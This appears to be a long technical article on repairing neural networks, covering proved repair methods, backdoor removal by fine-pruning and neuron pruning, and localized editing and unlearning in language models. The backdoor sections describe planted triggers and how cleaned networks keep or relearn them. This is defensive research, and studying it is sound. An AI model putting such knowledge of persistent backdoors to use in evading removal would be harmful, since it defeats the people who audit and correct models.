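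| Method | Accuracy gained on 9,000 other foggy digits | Accuracy lost on ordinary digits | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRNN | 31.5 points | 1.3 points | 5 seconds |
| PRDNN | 23.3 points | 2.1 points | 187 seconds |
| REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 490 seconds |
| Lookup table | 0 | 0 | Under 1 second |

REASSURE did no better than the lookup table, although its patches cover whole regions. Apparently the regions were so small that hardly any other foggy digits fell into them. The guard that confines each patch to its region prevents side effects, but it also prevents the patch from correcting similar errors elsewhere.

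The guarantee also does not prevent a repair from seriously reducing accuracy on other inputs. On a deeper digit classifier, PRDNN's repair raised accuracy on foggy digits by 9.2 points but lowered it on ordinary ones by 9.6. The worst case was a classifier that used GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU found in most language models. APRNN's repair again made the classifier label all 100 foggy pictures correctly, but accuracy on ordinary digits fell by 42 points.

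Minimizing the change in the weights does not always limit such damage, though it is meant to. Fu and Li examined digit classifiers repaired by an earlier method, which looks for the smallest change to the last layer that will alter the network's answers on a few marked pictures. Changing one answer lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 87.5%, and changing 25 lowered it to 6.7%, worse than guessing.

Proved repairs can also do worse on unseen inputs than unproved ones. In another of Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiments, PRDNN repaired a digit classifier on 100 lines, each running from a clear picture to a foggy version of it, so that the classifier was right at every degree of fog along each line. Accuracy on a foggy test set rose from 19.5% to 65.5%, and accuracy on clear digits fell by 5.9 points. Fine-tuning on points sampled from the same lines reached 79.5% on the foggy set and lowered accuracy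 on clear digits by 3.2 points. However, its results depended heavily on the size of the training steps, and with larger steps it reached only 57.2% on the foggy set and lowered accuracy on clear digits by 31 points.

A proof is more valuable for a whole region of inputs than for a finite list of pictures. Anyone can run the repaired network on the listed pictures and check the answers, as a programmer runs tests, but nobody can test infinitely many inputs one by one. Nawas and colleagues even count fine-tuning as provable repair if it continues until the network gets every picture in the repair set right, although it might never finish. For a finite list, the linear program's advantages are that it finds the smallest repair and can show when none exists.

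The guarantee for a list of pictures resembles SemFix's guarantee that a code patch passes its tests, while a guarantee for a region is closer to proving a code patch against a specification. A single sentence can specify the shop's `discount` function for every possible order. Engineers can write similar rules for an aircraft network, whose inputs are quantities such as distances and angles, and APRNN can enforce them everywhere.

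Nobody can write such a rule for shirts, because no formula defines which combinations of pixels show one. PatchPro instead uses regions of slightly altered pictures, which a computer can check, but these leave out almost every other picture of a shirt. As with code, a proof covers only the rules that someone wrote down, so an aircraft network that satisfies all five rules may still give bad advice in other situations.

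## Does pruning backdoor neurons remove the backdoor?

A backdoor should be the easiest kind of flaw for localized repair to remove. Unlike an ordinary error, an attacker adds it on purpose, and it has to leave the network's normal performance almost unchanged, or nobody would use the network. If the backdoor has its own neurons, a defender could delete them with little loss of normal performance.

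The defender usually doesn't know the trigger, and so has no negative inputs. CARE therefore uses a reconstructed trigger and SHARPEN uses a clean copy of the network, but fine-pruning needs only positive inputs.

### How fine-pruning works

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a network. The customer can check the finished network on correctly labelled inputs that the company has never seen. Earlier work on traffic signs had found that inputs with the trigger activate dormant neurons, which output zero or nearly zero on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks for recognizing faces and speech.

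Their method runs the clean inputs through the network and records the average activation of every neuron in one late layer. It then removes these neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest average, and measures accuracy on the clean inputs after each removal until it falls below a chosen limit. Finally, it fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

Here is the pruning step with invented numbers. The defender can see only the first column of averages:

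| Neuron | Average on clean inputs | Average on triggered inputs | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 | None |
| B | 0.01 | 2.40 | Weakens the backdoor |
| C | 0.02 | 1.90 | Weakens the backdoor |
| D | 0.60 | 0.50 | Lowers clean accuracy, so pruning stops |
| E | 1.10 | 0.90 | Not removed |

Liu and colleagues observed roughly these three phases in their networks. Pruning at first changed nothing, then disabled the backdoor, and then began to harm normal performance. Attack success dropped sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone. A defender cannot see this drop without the trigger, so they monitor clean accuracy instead. Pruning is local in that it affects only one layer, but it removes most of that layer, whereas Arachne changes about ten weights.

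The fine-tuning step repairs some of the damage from pruning. On its own, however, it may not reach the backdoor. Let neuron *j* receive the sum $z_j$ and output $a_j = \max(0, z_j)$. The gradients of the loss *L* for a weight leading into the neuron and a weight leading out of it are:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{i,j}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}\cdot \mathbf{1}[z_j>0]\cdot o_i \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{j,k}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\cdot a_j$$

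The symbol $\mathbf{1}[z_j>0]$ equals 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If the neuron is off for every clean input, both gradients stay zero. Gradient training on clean data therefore does not change its weights, whereas pruning removes exactly these neurons.

Pruning alone fails when the backdoor shares neurons with normal behaviour, as one would expect if networks represent more features than they have neurons. Fine-tuning can then help, because clean inputs activate the shared neurons and their weights change. But the clean data contain no triggers, so the loss does not measure the backdoor, and any weakening of it is a side effect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge having no strong guarantee that fine-tuning will always weaken the backdoor.

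### Faces, speech and traffic signs

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three networks with backdoors from earlier research. The first recognized the faces of 1,283 people, but identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. The second recognized spoken digits, and a certain background noise made it answer with the next digit up. The third found traffic signs in photographs and sorted them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. A yellow sticky note on a sign made it choose a wrong category.

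| | No repair | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, attack success | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, clean accuracy | 97.8% | About 4 points lower | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Speech, attack success | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech, clean accuracy | 99.0% | About 4 points lower | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Signs, attack success | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Signs, clean accuracy | 84.9% | About 4 points lower | 85.7% | 87.3% |

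Combining pruning with fine-tuning did at least as well as either step alone in every case and barely reduced accuracy on clean inputs. On versions of the three networks in which the backdoor shared neurons with normal behaviour, it reduced attack success to 0% for the face and speech networks and to 36.6% for the sign network. Fine-tuning took minutes, compared with days to train a large network from scratch.

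The dormant-neuron explanation fits the speech and traffic-sign networks better than the face network. Fine-tuning alone removed the face network's backdoor entirely, but it could not have changed the backdoor neurons if they were completely inactive on clean inputs. Perhaps they were slightly active.

The 28.8% for traffic signs is the relative loss of accuracy caused by putting a sticky note on the sign, which is how Liu and colleagues define attack success in this test. Any wrong answer counts in the attacker's favour. The repaired network therefore classified about 62% of signs with a note correctly, up from less than 1%. That is a large improvement, but the network is still not accurate enough for a driver to rely on.

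### Adversarial neuron pruning

Low activation on clean inputs is only an indirect sign that a neuron belongs to a backdoor. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues reported that performance dropped rapidly when they applied fine-pruning to a classifier for German traffic signs. They instead reconstructed the trigger first, by searching for the smallest pattern that would make the network assign every picture to a given category. They repeated this search for each category. An unusually small pattern suggested a backdoor, and they could then prune the neurons that the pattern activated.

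*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) identifies backdoor neurons by their sensitivity to small weight changes, which does not require a trigger. The method slightly disturbs the neurons' weights in the way that most raises the loss on clean inputs. In a backdoored network, this tends to produce the attacker's answer even without the trigger, which exposes the neurons involved. The method gives each neuron a factor between 0 and 1, adjusts these factors so that the network stays accurate both with and without the disturbance, and removes the neurons whose factors end up below a threshold. Fine-pruning, by contrast, selects neurons that clean inputs hardly use.

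### Which backdoors survive?

Researchers who propose a defence choose which backdoors to test it on, so broader comparisons are more informative. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested fine-pruning on eight kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers. All eight had attack success rates above 93% beforehand. Fine-pruning reduced the rate to between 0% and 13% for five kinds, but left it at about 59%, 72% and 73% for the other three. Accuracy on clean inputs changed by less than half a percentage point in every case.

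For the five kinds of backdoor that fine-pruning handled well, the remaining attack success may overstate the problem. Retraining the networks to resist small disturbances in the pictures left attack success very close to 10% for seven of the eight kinds. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so that 10% is probably the test pictures that already belong to the attacker's category. This retraining was more reliable than fine-pruning, but it lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 11 points.

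Pang and colleagues also measured how far backdoors have neurons of their own. They listed the most active neurons in a late layer for clean pictures, $N_c$, and for triggered ones, $N_t$, and calculated:

$$\text{separation} = 1 - \frac{|N_t \cap N_c|}{|N_t \cup N_c|}$$

A value of 0 means the two lists are identical, and 1 means they share no neurons. A clean network scored 0.03, while networks with six kinds of backdoor scored between 0.54 and 0.65. If each list had 100 neurons, these backdoor scores would mean that the lists for triggered and clean pictures shared between 52 and 63 neurons. The backdoors were therefore partly separate from normal behaviour, but more than half of the most active neurons were involved in both.

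After fine-pruning, the separation fell to between 0.18 and 0.27 for four of the six kinds of backdoor, but only to 0.37 and 0.38 for the other two, which were also among the three kinds that largely survived. Pang and colleagues explain that pruning is ineffective against these backdoors because they involve all of the neurons rather than a selected few.

*BackdoorBench* (2024) extended such comparisons to 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, on four datasets and four types of network. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) report the most recent results on this benchmark in *TARE*, counting a network as cleared if attack success falls to 5% or less. Fine-pruning cleared all 11 CIFAR-10 classifiers with BadNets, one of the oldest backdoors. On 23 networks with four other kinds of backdoor, published between 2017 and 2022, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a related method together succeeded in only one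 of 69 attempts, so fine-pruning cleared at most one of these networks.

Adversarial neuron pruning did better, clearing at least half of the networks with each of the four kinds of backdoor. But the benchmark sets the method's pruning threshold by checking attack success on the test images, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

Xu and colleagues also found that removal depends on how the backdoored network was originally trained. Training normally takes smaller steps towards the end. When they trained the BadNets classifiers with full-size steps throughout and changed nothing else, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and the related method succeeded in 15 of 33 attempts instead of all 33. Success with one network is therefore weak evidence about another with the same backdoor.

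Testing on small pictures may also make defences look better than they are. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that performance on simple datasets does not carry over to realistic ones. Fine-pruning was the third most common method that researchers compared new defences with.

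Fine-pruning seems to work less well on object detectors than on image classifiers. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried pruning thresholds from 10% to 90% on several detectors. Attack success fell below 50% for three of them, but only at thresholds above 50%, 60% or 70%, which also made the detectors much worse at finding ordinary objects. For one group of backdoors, attack success rose with the threshold. These backdoors apparently make objects disappear from the results, and a badly damaged detector misses objects whether or not a trigger is present.

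### What does cleaning cost a network without a backdoor?

A defender often cannot tell whether a network has a backdoor, so the defence may damage one that has none. Xu and colleagues measured this damage by training a twin for each backdoored network and applying the same defence to both. The twin's training used the same settings and random numbers but included at most ten triggered pictures, too few to create a working backdoor.

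Fine-pruning raised the clean accuracy of the backdoored BadNets classifiers by about 0.2 points but lowered that of their counterparts without backdoors by 1.05 points. The backdoored networks had started about two points lower, so fine-tuning had more accuracy to recover. Measuring only the backdoored networks would therefore miss the loss.

Adversarial neuron pruning lowered the twins' accuracy by 2.49 points, or by 6.44 points when Xu and colleagues used a threshold that a real defender could set. In a separate experiment, fine-pruning a network without a backdoor lowered its accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. A defender with all the clean data could train a new network instead, so the 1% case is closer to the situation fine-pruning is meant for.

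The training schedule also distorted some published estimates of how much defences reduce accuracy. For three of the benchmark's sixteen attacks, a mistake in adapting the settings kept the training steps from becoming smaller, so the resulting networks were less accurate than they should have been. Fine-pruning then appeared to improve them, raising the accuracy of one group of twins by 1.68 points. After Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, it lowered that group's accuracy by 0.86 points. Two of the 48 defence papers they read in full relied on such results to claim that their method did not reduce accuracy.

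### Does a low attack success rate mean the backdoor is gone?

A network may stop responding to the trigger but keep most of what it learned about the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by training cleaned image classifiers for five more passes over 1,000 pictures, a small number of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. For comparison, they gave the same training to networks that had never had a backdoor.

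The cleaned networks learned the backdoor from these few examples, while the networks without a backdoor hardly learned it. Attack success rose by about 82 percentage points on average in networks cleaned by adversarial neuron pruning, and by about 85 in those cleaned by FST, one of the best fine-tuning defences. All five standard defences tested showed the same weakness, on three datasets and several types of network. Fine-pruning was not one of the five, but it also works without knowing the trigger, so it may well share the problem.

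The experiment shows that the cleaned networks differed from networks that had never learned the backdoor, although both had a low attack success rate before the further training. Min and colleagues call this "superficial safety". The experiment does not show that backdoors return by themselves, because the further training included triggered pictures. Fine-tuning on clean pictures alone might not restore them.

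One repair that did last was fine-tuning the backdoored networks on pictures with the real trigger and the correct labels. Attack success stayed low even after the further training, rising only from 1.3% to 2.2% in one set of CIFAR-10 classifiers. This repair is rarely realistic because the defender must know the exact trigger, which is equivalent to having the failing test in program repair.

To compare the repairs more closely, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, $W_0$, with those of the cleaned one, $W_1$:

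$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

The mixture is the backdoored network at *t* = 0 and the cleaned network at *t* = 1. As the mixture moved from the cleaned network towards the backdoored one, attack success for the standard defences rose back above 20% at values of *t* below 0.5. For the repair with the real trigger, it stayed at 2% or less at the same points, and the backdoor returned only when more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network. The standard defences had apparently stopped at the first weights that gave a low attack success rate, near weights that still had the backdoor.

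Min and colleagues used this finding to design Path-Aware Minimization. It fine-tunes the network on pictures with a reconstructed trigger and correct labels, but calculates each gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored weights. The backdoor is stronger there, so training continues to weaken it after attack success has fallen. When they repeated the further training on the repaired networks, average attack success stayed below 8% on all three datasets. Clean accuracy was about two points lower than before the repair on CIFAR-10, and up to about five points lower on a dataset of more varied photographs.

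### Can cleaning introduce new weaknesses?

The first version of the TrojanZoo paper, from December 2020, reported that cleaning a network often makes it vulnerable in new ways. Pang and colleagues took a classifier with ten categories and a backdoor for one of them, and retrained it on correctly labeled pictures containing the trigger. After that, the Neural Cleanse search no longer found a backdoor. They then ran a second detection tool that also searches for small patterns that send pictures to a given category.

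Before the retraining, this tool had flagged only the category with the backdoor, but afterwards it flagged all ten categories. For each one, it found a small pattern that made the network choose that category for about 94% to 95% of pictures. The result was nearly the same whether the retraining used the original trigger or a reconstructed one.

This result is striking but narrow. It concerns retraining on triggered pictures, not pruning, and it depends on one tool's definition of a backdoor. It's also unclear whether the same retraining would have had this effect on a network that never had a backdoor. The finding no longer appears in the abstract or numbered conclusions of the paper's later version.

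Pang and colleagues tested essentially the same retraining repair that proved most durable in the experiments by Min and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Min and colleagues checked whether the original trigger would work again, while Pang and colleagues looked for any small pattern that would work. Measuring attack success on the original trigger cannot detect a weakness to other patterns, just as rerunning the failing test cannot reveal a security hole that a code patch opened elsewhere.

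### Why a dormant neuron is not dead code

Deleting dormant neurons looks like a familiar operation on programs. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the machine, often removes dead code, meaning code that can never run or whose result nothing uses. Consider this function for the shop:

```
def price(total, code):
    if code == "K7":
        return 0
    if total > 100000:
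        return total * 0.9
    return total
    print("done")
```

The last line is dead code because the function always returns before reaching it. A compiler can determine this from the code's structure without running any tests, and removing the line doesn't change the result for any input.

The first condition is a backdoor that gives free goods to anyone who knows the code "K7". The second is a genuine discount for very large orders. A test suite of ordinary orders triggers neither. If a programmer deleted all the code the tests never reach, that would remove the backdoor but also the discount, and every test would still pass.

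Fine-pruning resembles this second kind of deletion. A neuron that is dormant on the defender's clean inputs is untested but may still be useful, because it may respond to a rare kind of input that the sample does not include. Averaging adds to the risk. A neuron that outputs 5 on one picture in a thousand and 0 on the rest averages 0.005, so the method would remove it before a neuron that always outputs 0.01. Removing it would barely change clean accuracy, because at most one answer in a thousand would change.

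A verification program can sometimes prove that a neuron is dead by calculating an upper limit on its input for all allowed pictures. If the limit is below zero, the neuron never switches on, and removing it is as safe as removing the last line of the function. But a neuron that never switches on can't take part in a backdoor. Similarly, a working backdoor in code has to run when someone uses it, so a compiler that only removes dead code will always leave it in place. Removing a backdoor changes what the network does on some inputs, so no method can both remove it and guarantee that every output stays the same.

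Liu and colleagues were surprised that a tool could remove backdoors automatically, because in 2018 replacing suspicious code meant rewriting it by hand. A network can relearn part of its normal behaviour from clean examples, with little effort and without anyone understanding what pruning deleted. This makes aggressive deletion more practical in a network than in a program. Language models have since made rewriting code much easier too.

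## Does it help to fine-tune only the part judged responsible?

Fine-pruning deletes the neurons it selects and then trains the rest of the network. Many other repairs instead freeze most of the network and train only the selected part. This approach is common for language models because gradient training can adjust millions of weights together, which a search like Arachne's cannot.

### Training with most of the weights frozen

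A localization method first picks a part of the network, such as a layer or a set of neurons. Training then continues on the negative inputs, with a second term in the loss to preserve existing behaviour. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, use a loss of this form:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{neg}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights. The first term is the average loss on the inputs to correct. The second grows when the network departs from its original answers on other inputs, and λ sets how much that counts. Each training step changes weight *i* as follows:

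$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{neg}}}{\partial \theta_i} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{keep}}}{\partial \theta_i}\right)$$

The step size is η, and $m_i$ is 1 for weights in the chosen part and 0 for frozen weights. If every $m_i$ is 1, this is ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network.

Here is one step for two weights, with invented gradients, λ = 1 and η = 0.1:

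| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on inputs to correct | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Gradient on behaviour to keep | 1.5 | 0 |
| Change if the weight is trainable | +0.05 | +0.10 |

Training both weights lowers the loss on the errors by about 0.2 and raises the loss on the other inputs by about 0.075. Training either weight alone achieves half of that reduction, but training weight 1 alone still causes the full increase on the other inputs, and training weight 2 alone causes none. Freezing one weight therefore reduces the side effects here only if it is weight 1.

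Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio (2022) developed I-REPAIR in *Repairing misclassifications in neural networks using limited data*. It uses gradients to make localized changes that correct a finite list of misclassified inputs with little effect on correct answers, and it does not need the original training data. They report that I-REPAIR reduced the loss of accuracy by up to 90% compared with other repair methods. The 90% figure is the best case, and a comparison with other repair methods can't show how much of the advantage came from choosing particular weights.

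Training only a small part of a network can help because fewer weights change, which limits how much the network's output can change on any input. It can also help because the chosen weights are better ones to change. An experiment can separate these benefits by training the whole network, the chosen part and a random part of the same size. Comparing the random part with the whole network measures the effect of freezing most of the weights, and comparing the chosen part with the random part measures the effect of choosing that part.

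### Surgical fine-tuning of image classifiers

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, asked which layers to train when adapting a classifier to a new kind of picture. They trained one block of neighbouring layers in an already trained network on a small set of labelled new pictures (1,000 for CIFAR-10), keeping the other layers frozen. They then measured accuracy on further pictures of the new kind. For comparison, they trained all the weights on the same small set.

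Fine-tuning the best single block beat fine-tuning the whole network on every dataset, but which block was best depended on what had changed. The first block worked best for pictures with noise, blur and similar corruptions, beating full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 by almost 3 points on average. A middle block worked best when the categories stayed the same but contained different things, such as other kinds of vegetable. The last layer worked best when the relation between the pictures' features and labels had changed.

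Two extreme cases make this pattern plausible. Suppose the clothing classifier receives photographic negatives, so that a pixel with value *x* now has the value 1 − *x*. Reversing the sign of every first-layer weight and adding the sum of each neuron's old weights to its bias gives every neuron the same total as before, so no later layer has to change. Now suppose the categories are renumbered instead, as Lee and colleagues did in one test by turning label 0 into 9, label 1 into 8 and so on. Rearranging the weights of the last layer corrects every label, and the earlier layers can stay as they are.

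Lee and colleagues also used two collections of real pictures. One contains medical images from different hospitals, where lighting differs, and the other contains satellite images from different regions and times. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Trained part | Medical images | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| Embedding (the first layer) | **95.6** | 36.0 |
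| First three blocks | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | **44.9** |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |

A bad choice of what to train can hurt performance more than a good one helps. On the medical images, training only the last three blocks was 4.8 points worse than training everything, while training only the embedding was 3.3 points better. The comparison also favours surgical fine-tuning, because it sets the best of several blocks against a single alternative. Lee and colleagues partly answer this objection by choosing layers automatically, based on the size of the gradients relative to the weights. This also beat full fine-tuning, but did worse than the best block chosen by hand.

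The advantage of training only the first block on CIFAR-10 shrank as the number of new pictures grew. This suggests that freezing the other blocks prevents overfitting when data is scarce.

Another experiment separates the effect of freezing most of a network from the effect of choosing which part to train. Lee and colleagues let a network adapt to a stream of corrupted ImageNet photographs without labels, by training it to give more confident and consistent answers. Accuracy was 46.5% without adaptation and fell to 1.8% when all the weights were trained. Training only the last layer left it at 46.5%, and training only the first block raised it to 49.0%. Freezing most of the network prevented the collapse in both cases, but accuracy improved only when the first block was trained.

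These repairs are for a whole new kind of picture. The results measure accuracy only on that kind, so they don't show how many of the original pictures the network would now get wrong.

### Editing one fact in a language model

Most language models alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers combine information from different words, using several parallel units called heads. Feed-forward layers process the activations for each word separately. In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues published ROME (rank-one model editing), a method for replacing a single fact by changing one feed-forward layer. For example, it could make a model answer that a certain basketball player plays golf.

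ROME uses causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. The researcher runs the model on a sentence about a player and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it again with noise added to the player's name, so the model no longer gives the right answer. Finally, the researcher restores the saved activations at one layer and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. A large recovery suggests this layer carries the fact.

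Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, describe the layer's output matrix *W* as a memory of keys and values. The name and the relation produce a list of activations, the key *k*, and the matrix turns it into another list, the value *Wk*. To change the fact, ROME needs a new matrix that turns the player's key $k_*$ into a value $v_*$ that leads the model to answer "golf". A short gradient search finds $v_*$. Many matrices would meet this condition, and ROME uses the one that changes the outputs for ordinary text the least:

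$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The matrix *C* contains the average product of each pair of activations over ordinary text, including the average square of each activation. Suppose there are two activations, with average squares of 4 and 1 and an average product of 0. If the key is (1, 1) and one output has to rise by 1, then $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0.25, 1), and dividing by 1.25 to get the required rise gives weight changes of 0.2 and 0.8. ROME puts most of the change on the second weight because its activation is weaker in ordinary text. Changing both weights by 0.5 would also raise the output by 1, but the average squared disturbance on ordinary text would be 1.25 instead of 0.8.

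In a rank-one edit, every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector, so the edit can alter every weight in the matrix. Its effect is still narrow, because it leaves the output unchanged for any key orthogonal to $C^{-1}k_*$.

### Does tracing a fact show where to edit it?

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing that layer should work better than editing others. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They edited facts at different layers using ROME, fine-tuning of one or five layers, and MEMIT, a method related to ROME that can change several layers. They fitted a statistical model to predict an edit's success from the layer chosen, then checked whether adding the tracing result for that fact and layer improved the prediction.

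Causal tracing explained only a little more of the variation in success, at most 3.2% across all the methods and editing tasks. The link was strongest in fine-tuning for a task that, like causal tracing, adds noise to the input.

This shows that a layer is not necessarily the best one to edit just because restoring it recovers the fact. The statistical model already takes the layer into account, so the result doesn't rule out that some layers work better for facts in general. Facts may also still have a location in the network, and another way of choosing components might work.

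In code, too, finding a fault is separate from choosing where to make the change. A programmer can correct the shop's missing discount inside the `discount` function or subtract 5% on the checkout page instead. A test of the checkout passes either way, so passing it does not require editing the faulty line. But with the checkout fix, an invoice page that calls the same function would still show the wrong price.

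Research on unlearning, or training a model to lose particular knowledge or abilities, has raised similar doubts. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions removed knowledge as effectively as changing the regions a localization method had picked. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) accordingly treats evidence about location as only one factor in deciding which parameters to update.

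### Choosing components by their function

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide but argue that another kind of localization works. They distinguish two stages in recalling a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. In the lookup stage, certain feed-forward layers add information about the sport to the activations for the athlete's name. In the extraction stage, other components turn that information into an answer. Methods that only measure effects on the output tend to pick extraction components. Editing those may change the answer but leave the old information in place, much as correcting a checkout page would leave the faulty function behind it unchanged.

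To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations after each layer to predict an athlete's sport. They chose the feed-forward layers where its accuracy rose fastest. For facts that do not fall into a few categories, they traced which feed-forward layers supplied information to the extraction components.

Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned the chosen components in three language models with about 7 to 9 billion weights. The loss had one term for the new answers, one for other facts that should stay the same and one for ordinary text. They also trained the whole model, all of its feed-forward layers and a random selection of those layers. The lookup, tracing and random selections all contained the same number of weights.

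Edits to the lookup layers held up best when the question took a different form, such as multiple choice. They were also the most resistant to relearning. Guo and colleagues tested this by retraining each model on half of the original facts and checking whether the other half returned. Training only the parts selected by tracing often worked no better than training the whole model, and sometimes worked worse.

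The results agree with those of Hase and colleagues, who also found little value in causal tracing. They also show that the measure of success matters, because two edits can give the same answer to the original question but differ in how easily the old fact returns, as with the cleaned classifiers that quickly relearned their backdoors. However, choosing the lookup layers took manual analysis and some understanding of how the model recalls facts, and a repairer facing an unfamiliar error may have neither.

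Boglioni and colleagues put facts in known weights so that they didn't have to search for where the facts were stored. They trained language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on invented people's personal details. Training on each group of people could change only one randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. This is similar to altering one weight in a classifier to test whether Arachne can find it.

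They then tried to remove the details of half the groups. SimNPO, a leading method that trains the whole model, suppressed email addresses nearly as well as a method that was given the right weights and trained only those. But SimNPO's changes were barely more concentrated in those weights than chance would produce (an AUC of 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the other method).

The difference appeared after further training on other people's details. Boglioni and colleagues asked each model for the removed addresses up to 200 times, and the informed method leaked the fewest. But SimNPO was equally resistant for phone and driving-licence numbers.

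The experiment shows that knowing the right weights can help, but it does not show how much of the improvement comes from choosing those weights. The informed method and SimNPO used different losses, and none of the four methods in the main comparison trained a random set of weights of the same size. Ordinary training also does not confine a fact to a fixed 5% of the weights, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that normal models may not store facts very locally.

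### Comparisons with a random part

In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) compared training the 30% of a language model's components judged most important for answering yes-or-no questions with training a random 30% and training the whole model. They used several methods to select the important components. Most of these methods look for a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. In each case, they trained on 500 questions and tested the model on 300 others. They also measured perplexity on ordinary text, which was 11.05 before training. Perplexity is higher when the model predicts the next word less well.

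| Selection method | Accuracy: chosen | Random | Whole | Perplexity: chosen | Random | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 69.7% | 66.7% | 67.7% | 12.1 | 11.7 | 14.2 |
| EAP-IG | 67.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 12.0 | 13.9 | 20.6 |
| EAP | 65.3% | 65.7% | 68.3% | 14.1 | 13.8 | 22.0 |
| Taylor | 69.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 11.6 | 13.9 | 20.6 |

The first three methods look for circuits, while Taylor is a standard score for deciding what to prune. Fine-tuning the chosen part beat fine-tuning a random part by at most 3 points, or nine questions out of 300. Averaged over all 16 combinations of selection method and model, it was 0.1 points less accurate. Freezing the rest of the model did protect its ability to predict text, but Seth and colleagues conclude that this came from freezing 70% of the model, not from which 70% was frozen.

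The evidence for protection is weaker than it looks from the averages. The three runs that trained the whole model gave perplexities of 14.2, 20.6 and 22.0 under the same settings, so chance has a large effect, and the best of them matched the worst run that trained only a chosen part. All the runs used the same learning rate, and none included a term for preserving performance on ordinary text. A lower learning rate or such a term might also have protected the model when all of it was trained.

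The questions may also be a poor test of repair. The model started at 41.3%, worse than guessing, but the same model scored 75.5% when Seth and colleagues tested it with a standard evaluation program. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning the expected answer format, which many different parts of a model could learn.

Chen and colleagues compared the same three options on Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. They selected 800 weight matrices, roughly a fifth of the total. When they trained the model on arithmetic while trying to preserve its answers to science questions, both the chosen and the random matrices did better than the whole model. There was no substantial difference between the two. In a second experiment, they made the model unlearn either hazardous biology or the skill of completing a name that appeared earlier in the text:

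| Ability to remove | Trained part | Accuracy on it afterwards (lower is better) | Accuracy on science questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | Whole model | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| | Random | 28.4% | 44.1% |
| | Chosen | 26.4% | 45.7% |
| Completing a name | Whole model | 12.7% | 32.4% |
| | Random | 4.8% | 35.9% |
| | Chosen | 4.5% | 36.7% |

For completing names, almost all the benefit came from freezing part of the model. Training a random part removed 7.9 points more of the skill than training the whole model, and training the chosen part instead removed only another 0.3 points. For biology, training the chosen part beat training a random one by 2.0 points in forgetting and 1.6 in preserving science answers. But training the whole model preserved the science answers best, so neither restricted version beat it on both measures.

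Chen and colleagues think selecting which parts to fine-tune helps more with knowledge because feed-forward layers, which store much of it, keep their roles during training. Attention components change roles more, so an analysis of the model made before training becomes less accurate. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning mostly kept the same components in a circuit but considerably changed the connections between them.

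Other experiments show a clearer advantage for training the chosen part. *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained three language models on mathematics, coding and following instructions by rewarding good answers. Before training, the researchers ranked the attention heads by gradient size, then trained only the top half. This always beat training the bottom half and generally beat training a random half, although training a random half sometimes worked better on the smallest model. Training the top half often matched or exceeded training the whole model.

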